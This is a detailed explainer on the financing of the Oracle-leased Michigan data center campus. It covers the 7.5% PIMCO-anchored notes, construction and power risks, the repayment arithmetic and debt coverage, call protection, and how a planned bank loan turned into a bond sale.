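Until the campus is complete, the bondholders' collateral is a construction site and whatever money the issuer hasn't spent. If Oracle went bankrupt in the 2030s, they could sell or re-lease a finished data center. The issuer has owed interest on the full $14 billion since April 30, 2026, and by the end of November that interest had reached about $610 million.

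Some investors wanted a higher yield partly because a delay could threaten repayment, according to Investing.com's *Oracle-backed data centre bond faces investor skepticism over AI debt*. KBRA calls construction risk "elevated" because of possible delays, equipment constraints and a shortage of workers, but considers it "well-mitigated".

### The cost of raising all the money at once

Developers often pay for a building with a construction loan. The bank commits to a maximum amount, the developer draws money as bills arrive, and interest builds up only on what it has drawn. A bond raises the whole sum at once, so the issuer pays 7.5% on money it may not need for a year or more. It can invest the unspent cash, but this recovers only part of the interest. The gap between the two rates is called negative carry.

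Earnings on the unspent cash could offset about 27% of the $1.05 billion of annual interest. This estimate assumes that the issuer spends $14 billion evenly over the 20 months to the end of 2027 and earns 4% on what it hasn't spent. The unspent balance would then average $7 billion and earn about $280 million a year.

| Over 20 months, at 7.5% interest | Construction loan | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| Interest owed | $0.88 billion | $1.75 billion |
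| Earned on unspent cash | Nothing | $0.47 billion |
| Net cost | $0.88 billion | $1.28 billion |

On these assumptions, the bond costs about $410 million more. The real difference may be smaller, because banks charge a fee on money they have promised but not yet lent, and because some of the bond money was probably used immediately to repay the cost of work done since November 2025.

For that price, the owners have all the money in hand. With a construction loan, the bank could have refused the next advance if the project fell behind, and the owners would have had to refinance soon after completion.

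The bondholders handed over all their money at closing, so they can't withhold later payments. With project bonds, the unspent money is usually held in a controlled account, and the issuer can withdraw it only after an independent engineer confirms progress. No public document shows whether the Michigan notes have such an account. If there is one, the bondholders were safest at the start, when much of their collateral was cash. They would be most exposed in late 2027 if the issuer had spent nearly everything and most of the campus still wasn't operating.

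It is also unclear how the issuer pays interest before rent begins. Neither KBRA nor the joint announcement from Bank of America and the other companies mentions a reserve for it. The owners most likely included the interest in the project's budget. No principal should fall due during construction, since the notes pay only interest for their first six years, according to The Next Web.

Rent from the first data halls could help pay the interest. Suppose rent began as each hall was finished, the first at the end of 2026 and the second in mid-2027. If the three halls split the estimated $1.6 billion of annual rent equally, the first two would bring in about $800 million by January 2028, a little under half the interest owed by then. But KBRA says there is a "substantial schedule cushion" between construction and the lease timeline, so rent probably starts later. The cushion reduces the risk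 from a construction delay, but the issuer owes another $87.5 million of interest for every month before rent begins.

### What the construction contract and the reserve cover

Walbridge, which manages construction, is working under a guaranteed maximum price, meaning the owner pays its costs and a fee up to a cap, and Walbridge generally absorbs anything above it. The cap protects the bondholders if Walbridge underestimates how much labor or concrete it needs. It usually doesn't cover changes the owner orders or surprises for which the contract makes the owner responsible. The protection also depends on Walbridge's ability to pay. Walbridge is a private company with about 1,500 professional staff, and a large overrun on a contract of this size could be more than it can absorb.

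The issuer buys some of the equipment itself, and the cap may not cover those purchases. The final orders for fitting out the buildings were still pending when KBRA published its preliminary rating on April 24, but the issuer had placed them by May 1. Those orders should limit price increases, though suppliers can still deliver late.

The reserve for cost overruns, about 12.4% of the budget or roughly $2 billion, pays for problems the issuer is responsible for. Some of it may be included in Walbridge's price, because KBRA calls the figure the "total contingency" and builders commonly keep their own reserve.

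KBRA estimates that replacing Walbridge would cost 7% to 13% of the guaranteed maximum price. That price isn't public, but an untouched reserve would cover the full 13% if the price is below about 95% of the budget. The price is almost certainly below that level, since the budget probably also has to cover interest and the issuer's own equipment purchases.

A builder is most likely to fail after a project has gone wrong and the owner has spent much of the reserve. Finding a new builder also takes time, and three idle months would add more than $260 million of interest. KBRA doesn't say whether its estimate includes this interest.

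Finishing the buildings in stages, from December 2026 to January 2028, also gives the bondholders some protection. One working hall with a tenant is worth far more than three half-built ones, and Walbridge can apply what it learns on the first hall to the others. But the halls share two substations and the core building, which covers about 80,000 square feet according to ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals*. A serious problem with any of these could delay more than one hall.

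### Related's guaranty

KBRA says the guaranty from Related Digital's parent, The Related Companies, is "limited" and covers "construction completion". A completion guaranty is normally a promise to finish the buildings and pay for overruns that the budget can't cover, not to repay the notes. The word "limited" suggests a maximum amount or a list of exclusions, but neither is public. KBRA doesn't mention a similar promise from Blackstone, which apparently supplied most of the equity.

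Related says it has more than $100 billion of assets "owned or under development", but that figure overstates what it could pay because it includes unfinished projects and doesn't subtract debts. Related Digital also has data center projects in Ontario, Wyoming, Missouri, Illinois and Texas. If electrical equipment or skilled labor became much more expensive, several of these projects could need money from Related at the same time as the Michigan campus.

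### If a building is six months late

Suppose the third data hall is due in January 2028 and Walbridge finishes it in July. Oracle has no right to terminate the lease over the delay, so the issuer still has a tenant when the hall opens. This protection matters most if demand for computing has fallen by then and Oracle wants to end the lease.

Whether the issuer loses any rent depends on when the lease says rent begins. If rent on the third hall was due to start in July or later, the cushion absorbs the whole delay. If rent was due from January, Oracle would owe about $267 million for six months in which it couldn't use the hall. A fixed rent date, read literally, requires this payment, and KBRA lists the date among the protections against construction risk. However, leases often postpone rent when the landlord delivers late, and Oracle probably wouldn't have agreed to pay indefinitely for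 an unfinished building. If the Michigan leases contain such an exception, the issuer would lose the $267 million.

Even then, rent from the other two halls might cover the interest. It would come to $533 million over the six months, against $525 million of interest. But if rent starts lower and rises over the years, at an initial $1.2 billion a year for example, the two halls would bring in $400 million and leave the issuer $125 million short.

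The issuer would also have to deal with the cost of six more months of building. Walbridge should pay any costs above its cap, the reserve should pay for problems that are the issuer's responsibility, and Related's guaranty should help if the reserve runs out. The guaranty helps get the hall finished and the lease terms preserve the rent, but neither clearly covers interest that falls due during the delay.

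A fault that delayed the whole campus would cost more. If no hall could earn rent for six months, the issuer would need $525 million for interest alone. The reserve could cover nearly four times that amount if it were intact and the issuer were allowed to use it for interest. The bonds could also lose market value without a missed payment, since KBRA may lower its rating if construction falls behind or a weaker builder replaces Walbridge.

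### Progress by late 2026

Satellite images described in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026) showed groundwork for the first building in mid-March. Oracle (2026) described the first data hall as "nearing completion" on June 1, less than three months later, so it can only have meant the outer structure. A later update in Oracle's *AI Data Centers*, on a page with announcements up to October 23, describes the first hall as fully enclosed. Workers were still installing and testing the core electrical systems. Completion in December is possible, but builders often discover faults during testing.

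Most of the labor was also still to come. The workforce grew from about 700 in early June to more than twice that in late August. If an average of 2,000 people worked 45 hours a week from then until January 2028, they would add almost seven million hours to the one million already worked. By that rough estimate, workers had put in about an eighth of the total hours by the end of the summer.

This makes the supply of workers important. In June, the United Association's recruiting flyer *Are you interested in long-term work on The Barn Data Center Project* (2026) advertised $53.15 an hour for plumbers and pipefitters, plus $6 an hour for shift work. Strikes are less of a concern because a project labor agreement covers all 14 building trades unions involved, and such agreements normally prohibit strikes.

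Estimates of when the campus will be ready range over about a year:

| Source | Date | What the date refers to |
|---|---|---|
| ENR | Fourth quarter of 2027 | Target for completion |
| KBRA | January 2028 | Substantial completion of the last building |
| Buck | Early 2028 | Campus running |
| United Association | April 2028 at the earliest | End of construction |
| Epoch AI | End of 2028 | All three data halls operating |

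The first four dates are easy to reconcile. A building is substantially complete when its owner can use it for its purpose, even if minor work remains, so pipefitters could still be working in April 2028 even if the project is on schedule. Epoch AI's date is later because it depends on the power supply. DTE is due to provide the full load in December 2027 but can extend that deadline by a year, and Epoch AI assumes it will.

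### Electricity

At full size the campus will draw about 1,383 megawatts, or 13% of DTE's projected peak demand for 2026, based on figures in ENR. Oracle reports that all 18 transmission towers are complete. The batteries may be harder to finish on time. The design includes only 12 emergency generators, compared with nearly 600 for a typical campus of this scale, because it relies on battery storage that DTE will own and operate. If the batteries are late, Oracle might be unable to run finished halls at full power.

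The bondholders would then depend on how the leases define a finished building. Oracle's subsidiary Green Chile Ventures signed the power contracts, so obtaining electricity appears to be Oracle's job, and Oracle should owe rent while it waits for DTE. But if the issuer promised to deliver halls with working power, Oracle could argue that a hall without it wasn't finished. Oracle has a reason to avoid a long dispute because its main power contract requires it to pay for at least 80% of the contracted demand whether or not it uses the electricity.

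Those contracts have also been challenged in court. Michigan's utility regulator approved them in December 2025 without a contested case, a proceeding in which outside parties can demand documents and present testimony. Attorney General Dana Nessel appealed on April 17, 2026, a week before the bonds priced, arguing that the law required one. According to ENR, a win for Nessel could send the contracts back to the regulator for a full review. That probably wouldn't stop Walbridge from building, but it could reopen the terms of the power supply just as the halls began to need it. Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026) reported that the companies said in April the project was on schedule despite the litigation. In October, Nessel also challenged the regulator's approval of DTE's contracts for a Google data center, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG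 Nessel Challenges MPSC Approval of DTE’s Google Data Center Contracts* (2026).

### Permits and local opposition

On January 16, the state issued a wetlands permit that allows the developer to disturb a stream temporarily and build three stormwater structures (Planet Detroit, 2026). KBRA said in April that the project had all its key permits, but that evidently didn't include every permit the campus needed. In August the state was still collecting comments on a permit for the campus to discharge treated sewage into the Saline River, according to WEMU's *Saline wants answers from EGLE on proposed data center wastewater permit* (2026). The City of Saline, which has its own treatment plant downstream, wanted more information first. A late permit would be inconvenient, but Related Digital could presumably have the sewage trucked away for a while.

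A resident has also asked the State Tax Commission to block the township's tax break, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break, an attorney argues* (2026). If she succeeds, Oracle will pay more tax, but construction will not take longer.

The neighbor's planned appeal over the township's settlement could do more damage, because the project's right to build depends on that settlement. An appeals court could in theory reopen the zoning dispute, but the buildings already stand, and judges are usually reluctant to order a remedy as drastic as removing them.

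## How the bonds pay interest and return principal

Oracle's rent must cover the interest on the notes at first, and later both the interest and the repayment of the $14 billion principal. At the fixed 7.500% coupon, interest is $1.05 billion a year until the issuer begins repaying principal. The notes mature on March 30, 2045, according to a list of bonds held by a fund of the investment manager Capital Group.

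Bloomberg reported that the bonds sold at a price of 98.75. At that price, the issuer raised $13.825 billion before the banks' fees, which are private, so it has to repay at least $175 million more than it received.

### How firm the repayment schedule is

The repayment schedule is much less certain than the coupon. The Next Web reports a 19.5-year term, with six years of interest-only payments followed by 13 years of amortization (repaying principal in installments). It doesn't name a source for the schedule, and the two periods add up to half a year less than the stated term.

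The sale closed on April 30, 2026, and the notes mature on March 30, 2045, 18 years and 11 months later. Thirteen years before maturity is March 30, 2032, 5 years and 11 months after closing. The six-year and 13-year figures therefore fit the maturity date well, but the 19.5-year figure does not. It may come from an earlier version of the terms or be the length of Oracle's leases.

KBRA confirms that the notes amortize, but neither its announcements nor the law firms' give the start date or size of the principal payments. The split between six and 13 years is plausible, but only one outlet reported it, without citing a source.

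### A worked example

Suppose the term is exactly 19 years and the issuer pays every six months, as most US corporate borrowers do. For the first six years it pays only interest. It then makes 26 equal payments, each covering the interest due and some principal, as with a home mortgage. The interest rate for each half-year is 3.75%, half the annual rate of 7.5%.

Interest-only payment = $14 billion × 0.0375 = $525 million

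Level payment = $14 billion × 0.0375 ÷ (1 − 1.0375⁻²⁶) = $852 million

The second formula gives the size of each of the 26 equal payments that would pay off the debt. Debt service, the interest plus principal due, would rise from $1.05 billion a year to about $1.70 billion in 2032, an increase of 62%.

| Year of the notes | Interest | Principal | Debt service | Owed at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
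| 1 to 6, each year | $1.05 billion | None | $1.05 billion | $14.0 billion |
| 7 | $1.04 billion | $0.67 billion | $1.70 billion | $13.3 billion |
| 13 | $0.67 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.70 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 19 | $0.09 billion | $1.61 billion | $1.70 billion | Nothing |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

The debt shrinks slowly at first because most of each early payment is interest. The amount still owed equals the value of the remaining payments, discounted at 3.75% per half-year. Halfway through amortization, in September 2038, 13 payments remain:

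Balance = $852 million × (1 − 1.0375⁻¹³) ÷ 0.0375 = $8.64 billion

At that point the issuer would still owe 62% of what it borrowed. The balance wouldn't fall to $7 billion until March 2040, when the buildings would be about 12 years old.

Interest would total $6.3 billion in the first six years. The 26 later payments come to $22.16 billion, of which $8.16 billion is interest. Total interest over the life of the notes is therefore about $14.5 billion, slightly more than the principal. Equal payments from the start would reduce that interest by about $2 billion, but the issuer would have to begin repaying principal before the campus was earning rent.

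The payment schedule might not be level, because rent in long leases often rises by a fixed percentage each year and lenders can let principal payments rise with it. If debt service grew by 3% a year during amortization, it would start at about $1.46 billion and end near $2.08 billion. At the halfway point, the issuer would owe $9.7 billion, which is $1 billion more than in the level example, so bondholders would have more at risk on an aging campus.

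### How to calculate the yield

The yield is the discount rate at which all the promised payments together are worth what buyers paid. In the level example, with y as the annual yield and t counting half-years, the equation in billions of dollars is:

13.825 = Σ 0.525 ÷ (1 + y/2)ᵗ for t = 1 to 12, plus Σ 0.852 ÷ (1 + y/2)ᵗ for t = 13 to 38

No simple formula gives y, so it has to be found by trial and error in a spreadsheet. The payments are worth $14 billion at 7.5%, which is too high, and $13.77 billion at 7.7%, which is too low, so y is about 7.65%. This is twice the half-yearly rate, which is how US bond yields are usually quoted. With compounding, it is equivalent to 7.8% a year.

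The uncertainty about the repayment schedule hardly affects this yield, because the bonds' discount is only 1.25%. If the issuer repaid all the principal at maturity, the yield would be about 7.63%.

### How much rent the payments require

The debt service coverage ratio, or DSCR, compares the issuer's cash with its debt payments:

DSCR = cash available to pay debt in a period ÷ interest and principal due in that period

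At 1.00, the issuer has exactly enough. KBRA expects an average of 1.14 in its rating case, the forecast on which it based the rating. A week earlier, it had based its preliminary rating on an average of 1.13.

Oracle pays the operating costs, so the issuer's available cash should be close to the rent. At a debt service coverage ratio (DSCR) of 1.14 and level debt payments of $1.704 billion a year, the annual rent would be about $1.94 billion (1.14 × $1.704 billion), leaving $239 million after debt service. The issuer could absorb a fall in rent of up to 12.3% (1 − 1/1.14), or about 45 days' rent. If one of the three data halls stopped producing its third of the rent, the DSCR would drop to 0.76 and the issuer would be $409 million short each year.

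This rent is higher than the $1.6 billion from spreading repayment evenly over 19 years, because six interest-only years leave less time to repay the same principal. The actual rent could be between the two, and it probably changes over time.

KBRA doesn't say which years its average includes, which makes a large difference to the rent it implies. If rent is flat from spring 2028 and the average includes all 17 years to maturity, coverage would be high in the four interest-only years, so a rent of $1.69 billion a year would produce an average of 1.14. But that rent is slightly less than the $1.70 billion due every year from 2032, and KBRA would hardly have given an investment-grade rating to notes it expected to fall short for 13 years. Either the average mainly reflects the repayment years, or the rent and principal payments follow a different path from the one in the example.

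### Why a small margin can be enough

A 14% margin is safer here than it would be for a hotel, whose income changes every night, because Oracle's rent is set by contract and the leases give Oracle few ways to reduce it.

The triple-net terms matter as much as the fixed rent. A landlord who collected $2.94 billion and spent $1 billion of it on electricity, staff and repairs would have the same $1.94 billion left for lenders, but a 24% rise in those costs would use up the entire margin. The Michigan issuer doesn't face that risk once construction is finished.

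Lenders therefore allow more debt against this kind of lease. *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), a briefing by Clifford Chance, a law firm that worked on the Michigan deal, says that rating agencies require higher coverage and cash reserves for maintenance when the landlord pays the operating costs. If investors had required a DSCR of 1.40, the same rent would have supported only $11.4 billion of notes (14 × 1.14 ÷ 1.40). The owners would have needed another $2.6 billion of equity, more than doubling their investment.

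The margin is suited to small problems, such as a temporary rent reduction after a fire. If Oracle stopped paying rent altogether, even a DSCR of 1.40 would give little protection, because there would be no rent to pay bondholders with. A separate cash reserve would allow payments to continue for a while. Project bonds often have a reserve equal to six months of debt service, which would be about $850 million here, but KBRA's announcements don't mention one.

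### Repaying the notes without a lease renewal

The rent Oracle owes under the current leases should repay the notes in full, which KBRA cites as a reason for its rating. Clifford Chance lists the Michigan campus among deals in which the lease runs through the bond's maturity.

A shorter lease would leave the bondholders depending on Oracle to renew. In the level example, the issuer would still owe $7 billion if the leases ended in March 2040. Oracle would have no obligation to renew, and it could use the approaching deadline to demand a lower rent. Clifford Chance says the agencies give little or no value to renewals that are optional for the tenant.

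Long notes also avoid refinancing risk, the danger that debt falls due when new loans are scarce or expensive. PIMCO wanted the notes to last as long as Oracle's lease, while Bank of America and Related first wanted shorter, cheaper debt, according to the Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished.

If the owners had borrowed the $14 billion for five years at 6.5%, paying only interest, they would have saved $140 million a year compared with the notes, or $700 million in all. But the whole $14 billion would have fallen due in spring 2031, and the issuer could have repaid it only by borrowing again or selling the campus.

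If new lenders then wanted 9.5% interest, full repayment over the remaining 14 years and the same coverage of 1.14, a rent of $1.94 billion would support this much debt:

New loan = $0.852 billion × (1 − 1.0475⁻²⁸) ÷ 0.0475 = $13.05 billion

The owners would have to find the missing $950 million or risk losing the campus, even though Oracle had never missed a payment. If the new lenders also required coverage of 1.30, the gap would be about $2.6 billion. If rates had fallen instead, refinancing would save the owners money for another 14 years.

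In exchange for this protection, the bondholders stay exposed to Oracle for much longer than a five-year lender, who has to judge whether Oracle will be able to pay until 2031. In the level example, the average dollar of principal stays outstanding for almost 14 years, and the last repayment arrives in 2045.

### Early repayment

The owners wanted a call option, the right to repay the notes before maturity, partly so they could switch to cheaper debt once the campus was finished. The option would also make it easier to sell the campus free of the notes or to borrow more against it.

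Some investors asked to remove a clause letting the issuer repay early, according to AI Directory's summary of an April Financial Times report. The issuer would use this option mainly when market rates fell, and investors would then have to reinvest at lower rates. If rates rose, the issuer would keep the notes, and investors would go on earning 7.5% while new bonds paid more.

Suppose that by March 2032 investors would accept a 6% yield on notes like these. The 26 remaining payments would then be worth $15.24 billion. If the issuer could repay at par, bondholders would receive $14 billion, losing $1.24 billion of value to the owners. PIMCO's clients would bear about $880 million of that loss if they still held $10 billion of the notes.

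A make-whole premium is a common way to prevent this. The issuer may repay whenever it likes, but it must pay bondholders roughly what the future payments would be worth if they were almost free of risk. The usual formula is:

Repayment price = the greater of par and Σ remaining payment ÷ (1 + (T + s)/2)ᵗ, plus any interest owed to date

T is the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar length, and s is a small spread that the contract fixes in advance. The premium is whatever the issuer pays above par, leaving out the interest owed to date. With an assumed spread of 0.5 percentage points and repayment in March 2032, the results would be:

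| Treasury yield | Discount rate | Repayment price | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 4.0% | $17.15 billion | $3.15 billion |
| 4.5% | 5.0% | $16.15 billion | $2.15 billion |
| 5.5% | 6.0% | $15.24 billion | $1.24 billion |
| 7.0% | 7.5% | $14.00 billion | None |

If Treasuries yielded 4.5% and the issuer could borrow at 6%, refinancing would save it $1.24 billion in present value but cost $2.15 billion in premium. Refinancing would save money overall only if the issuer could borrow at less than half a percentage point above Treasury yields, which is very unlikely for a company with one tenant. A make-whole clause lets the owners repay the notes early if they want to sell the campus, but it removes nearly all the gain from a cheaper loan.

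Neither the companies nor the banks have published the full early-repayment clause. PIMCO reportedly obtained protection for its returns, which may be a make-whole premium. The contract might instead ban early repayment for some years and then allow it at a fixed premium. If that premium were 3%, for example, the issuer would pay only $420 million extra in 2032. Refinancing at 6% would then leave the owners about $815 million better off, at the bondholders' expense.

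## How a planned bank loan became a bond sale led by PIMCO

Bank of America first planned to finance the campus with a construction loan rather than bonds running to 2045. It spent the winter of 2025–26 looking for lenders, while Related Digital was already moving earth, and returned to PIMCO's terms only in the spring. Most of the public details of the talks come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg and the Financial Times. The companies have confirmed who took part in the final deal, but not what each side asked for.

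| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 10, 2025 | Saline Township refuses to rezone the land, and Blackstone pauses its talks | Public record for the vote, unnamed sources for the pause |
| October 2025 | The township settles with the developer | Public record |
| Late 2025 | PIMCO offers to anchor the debt if it takes the form of long-term bonds | Unnamed sources |
| December 17, 2025 | Oracle confirms that Blue Owl is not in the deal | Company statement |
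| January 28, 2026 | Bank of America is seeking $14 billion of debt, and Blackstone is considering lending some of it | Unnamed sources |
| April 7, 2026 | PIMCO is in talks over the $14 billion | Unnamed sources |
| April 17, 2026 | The target date for completion passes | Terms seen by reporters |
| April 24, 2026 | The notes price | Company announcement |
| April 30, 2026 | The transaction closes | Law firm's statement |

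### Blue Owl's withdrawal

Blue Owl would probably have arranged up to $10 billion of financing and made a large equity investment, according to the Financial Times' *Oracle’s $10bn Michigan data centre in limbo after Blue Owl funding talks* (2025). The newspaper's sources said Blue Owl withdrew because lenders wanted stricter lease and debt terms, which made the project less profitable for it than its earlier Oracle deals, and because it worried about delays at the site. A source in Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks from $10 billion* (2025) stressed that Blue Owl considered the leases less favorable than the ones it had helped to structure. At Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, Blue Owl was aiming for returns as high as 25%.

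Oracle gave a different account. Bloomberg's *Oracle Says Blue Owl Not in Michigan Deal, Talks on Track* (2025) quotes its statement that Related Digital had chosen "the best equity partner from a competitive group of options". Related Digital called reports that Blue Owl had walked away "unequivocally false", according to Carmody's *Developers dispute that financing for Michigan data center project is "in limbo"* (2025).

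These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Neither company denied in its statement that lenders had asked for stricter terms. If Blue Owl wanted a better deal and Related Digital preferred another investor's offer, each could believe that it had ended the talks. Related Digital had another candidate, since Blackstone's talks had begun before the township settled in October. But Blackstone hadn't signed anything by December 17, so Oracle was a little early in saying that Related Digital had "selected" its partner.

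The news sent Oracle's shares down 5.4% that day, even though Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) described the financing as largely moving along as expected. Investors were already nervous about Oracle. A week earlier, it had disclosed that its lease commitments had risen from $100 billion to $248 billion in three months, the Financial Times reported. Anyone considering a loan to the Michigan campus had to ask how Oracle would pay the rent on all its leases.

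### Blackstone's changing role

Blackstone had stopped negotiating when the township refused the rezoning, according to Bisnow. This was sensible, because a company with no right to build on its farmland has little to offer lenders. The settlement removed that obstacle. The township's attorney called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" in an interview with Planet Detroit (2025), after lawyers had warned that the developer's side could add a claim for large damages.

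By late January, Blackstone was considering a loan to the project on top of its equity, while other investors "balked at the risks", according to Bloomberg. Blackstone eventually committed about $2 billion, half of what it had first considered, and apparently all of it was equity.

It's unclear what the original $4 billion or so consisted of. If it was all equity, adding it to the $14 billion of debt that Bank of America wanted in January would have made about $18 billion, more than the campus needed. Blackstone may have been thinking of an earlier plan with less debt, which would fit the figure of up to $10 billion from the Blue Owl talks. Or the $4 billion may have included the loan that Blackstone was considering in January. In that case, PIMCO's purchase probably made the loan unnecessary.

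### Why banks had little room for another Oracle loan

In a construction loan of this size, a few lead banks commit to lend the whole amount and then sell pieces of the loan to other banks and investors, a process called syndication. The lead banks earn fees, and selling the pieces lets them make other loans. If the pieces don't sell, the lead banks have far more exposure to one project than they wanted.

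Banks had already made two very large loans for Oracle's data centers, one of about $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin and another of about $18 billion for New Mexico. About 20 banks shared the New Mexico loan, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). Their shares averaged about $900 million before they sold any of the loan. A Michigan loan would have raised the total from about $56 billion to about $70 billion, with Oracle as the tenant in every case.

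JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG, which led the $38 billion loan, had spent more than six months trying to sell it, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt*, a summary of a May 2026 Financial Times report. The Michigan negotiations therefore happened while other banks were trying to sell debt that depended on the same tenant. Some of those banks offered their loans at a discount. "Banks very quickly start choking," said Matthew Moniot of the investment firm Man Group about deals of this size.

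Many buyers also couldn't take on more exposure to Oracle, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in EMARKETER's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*. Oracle sold $25 billion of its own bonds in early February, Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong noted in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*. An investor with a fixed limit on lending to Oracle could use it up on those bonds instead.

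The strain went beyond Oracle's lenders. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley held early talks about a "significant risk transfer" on a portfolio of AI infrastructure loans, according to Fortune (2025). In such a deal, the bank keeps the loans but pays investors to take some of the losses if borrowers default, which lets it lend more. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks* also describes major banks reaching their internal risk limits.

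Still, the banks sold most of the $38 billion loan. A person familiar with it, quoted in Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*, called the effort successful overall and said the slowdown came at the tail end. A later summary, AllMind AI's *JPMorgan, MUFG near completion of Oracle’s $38 billion data center loan*, put the unsold part at less than $1 billion. But there weren't enough buyers for Oracle-linked loans to absorb another $14 billion at the same time.

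### Did banks retreat because they doubted AI?

The Next Web's simpler explanation is that PIMCO bought so much of the debt because US banks had retreated, citing doubts that demand for AI infrastructure would last. It cites TD Cowen analysts for the claim that the banks retreated. Bloomberg reported in July, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives, that Bank of America did receive initial investor interest in shorter, cheaper debt, but that "the timing proved tricky" because lenders were struggling to sell their earlier Oracle loans.

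Bloomberg's version fits the sequence of events better. PIMCO proposed long-term bonds in late 2025, before TD Cowen's January note about Oracle projects, so it wasn't simply called in after the banks had left. The note's wording was also milder than "retreat". TD Cowen described cases "where US banks are still open to lending", though at spreads normally charged to borrowers with junk ratings.

Doubts clearly played some part, because lenders don't charge such spreads just because they are busy. But many of the doubts seem to have been about Oracle. One person familiar with its deals told the Financial Times that Oracle faced tougher lease terms than Amazon or Microsoft, and Briefly's source said that banks and institutions were wary of too much exposure to Oracle in particular. If banks had stopped believing in AI demand altogether, they should have been just as wary of Amazon's and Microsoft's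 data centers.

The two explanations also reinforce each other. When investors worry about Oracle, they buy fewer pieces of its loans. Banks then hold those loans longer and reach their limits sooner, even if the bankers are confident about AI.

Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo helped sell the Michigan notes, so the big US banks hadn't abandoned the project. That doesn't prove they would have lent the money themselves, because a bank that sells bonds normally holds them very briefly, while a construction lender may carry the risk of the loan for years.

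PIMCO could take on more of the debt than a bank could because it invests its clients' money. A bank has to back its loans with capital from its shareholders. For example, if it needed capital equal to 10% of its ordinary corporate loans, holding $10 billion of them would require $1 billion. PIMCO manages about $2.3 trillion, so a $10 billion purchase was about 0.4% of its clients' assets, although individual funds may have invested a larger share of theirs.

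### The bargain with PIMCO

In late 2025, Dan Ivascyn, PIMCO's chief investment officer, was willing to anchor the deal if the debt was issued as long-term bonds with a higher yield. He has a team of 30 to 40 people overseeing the firm's AI infrastructure investments and personally approves each investment. Christian Stracke, PIMCO's president, told Bloomberg that the firm takes a leading role only "where we can structure the deals and drive the terms". About 30 lawyers at Greenberg Traurig (2026) worked on the Michigan purchase for PIMCO's funds and accounts.

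The length of the debt was the main obstacle, according to Bloomberg's article in Advisor Perspectives.

| Term | Bank of America and Related first wanted | PIMCO wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter-term debt | Debt as long as Oracle's lease | Notes due in 2045 |
| Cost | Lower interest | A higher yield | 7.5% coupon |
| Early repayment | A call option | Protection for its returns | A call option with that protection |

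PIMCO had the stronger bargaining position by spring. Builders were already at work, so the owners presumably had to pay the bills themselves, or with temporary loans, until the long-term debt arrived. Waiting cost the owners money every month but cost PIMCO very little. The owners also had few alternatives, since the loan market was crowded and no other buyer for $10 billion of debt had publicly emerged.

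PIMCO had reason to want the deal, though, because a firm of its size needs large investments to make any difference to its clients' returns. Bloomberg observed that PIMCO can't simply skip the biggest deals in the debt market.

In the final deal, PIMCO's clients got a higher yield and a claim on Oracle's rent until the debt is repaid. In return, they gave up the safety of being repaid in a few years. They also financed the construction period. More commonly, a bank lends while the campus is being built, and bond investors replace the bank once the tenant is paying rent.

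Related Digital and Blackstone gave up a lower interest rate and much of the benefit of refinancing later. In return, one buyer committed to most of the debt, and the companies won't have to find new lenders as soon as the buildings open. Blackstone also kept its investment to about $2 billion.

It isn't public whether the owners or Oracle are paying for the higher rate. Each quarter of a percentage point on $14 billion costs $35 million a year. If Oracle's rent was fixed before the owners knew their interest rate, the extra interest comes out of their profit. But leases for custom-built data centers sometimes set the rent as a percentage of the project's cost, which can include financing, and Oracle would then pay some of the difference. Oracle had agreed to a long lease before the sale, but lenders demanded changes to it during the talks, so the rent may have changed.

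Bank of America completed the deal without having to hold a $14 billion loan, though it didn't get the debt structure it first wanted. Its competitors were still selling Oracle debt from the previous autumn, so avoiding the loan was probably worth more to the bank than the interest it gave up.

The claim that PIMCO got the terms it wanted calls for some caution because it comes from people familiar with the talks, and PIMCO benefits from a reputation for dictating terms. PIMCO, Bank of America, Blackstone and Oracle all declined to comment. The outcome does match the demands attributed to PIMCO, since the notes are long-term, carry a 7.5% coupon and fund most of the campus. But how hard the other side resisted, and whether PIMCO accepted a lower rate than it first requested, can't be checked.

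### How the banks sold the notes

PIMCO may at first have been willing to commit to the entire debt. On April 7 it was in talks to help provide roughly $14 billion and could then sell some of it to others, according to Bloomberg's *Pimco Said to Weigh $14 Billion Debt Deal for Oracle Data Center* (2026). Two days later GMT8 Press summarized a report that PIMCO was trying to sell part of the debt it had "provided". The notes didn't exist yet, so PIMCO was probably looking for other investors to share a commitment, not selling bonds it owned.

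The terms circulating that week listed April 17 as the expected completion date. The notes priced a week later, and the companies haven't explained the delay. Finding the other buyers or finishing the documents may have taken longer than expected.

Bank of America, which had helped design the deal as structuring agent, was one of the four initial purchasers, with Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Credit Agricole. Initial purchasers normally resell the notes almost immediately. Under Rule 144A, they can resell them only to "qualified institutional buyers", mostly institutions with at least $100 million invested in securities. These buyers receive a private offering document instead of a registered prospectus, and they can later trade the notes among themselves.

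Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo were also advising Related Digital, so they were helping the borrower seek good terms while selling its debt to investors who wanted terms that favored lenders. Banks commonly do both, and large buyers such as PIMCO hire their own lawyers partly for this reason.

PIMCO's commitment meant the banks had to find buyers for about $4 billion of notes instead of $14 billion. If split equally, that is $1 billion per bank, about what each lender had taken on average in the New Mexico loan, but the banks would hold it for days instead of years. The list of buyers is private. A Capital Group fund is known to hold some of the notes, though it could have bought them after the sale.

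Greenberg Traurig confirms that PIMCO-managed funds were the biggest buyer, but it calls their share only "a significant portion" and gives no amount.

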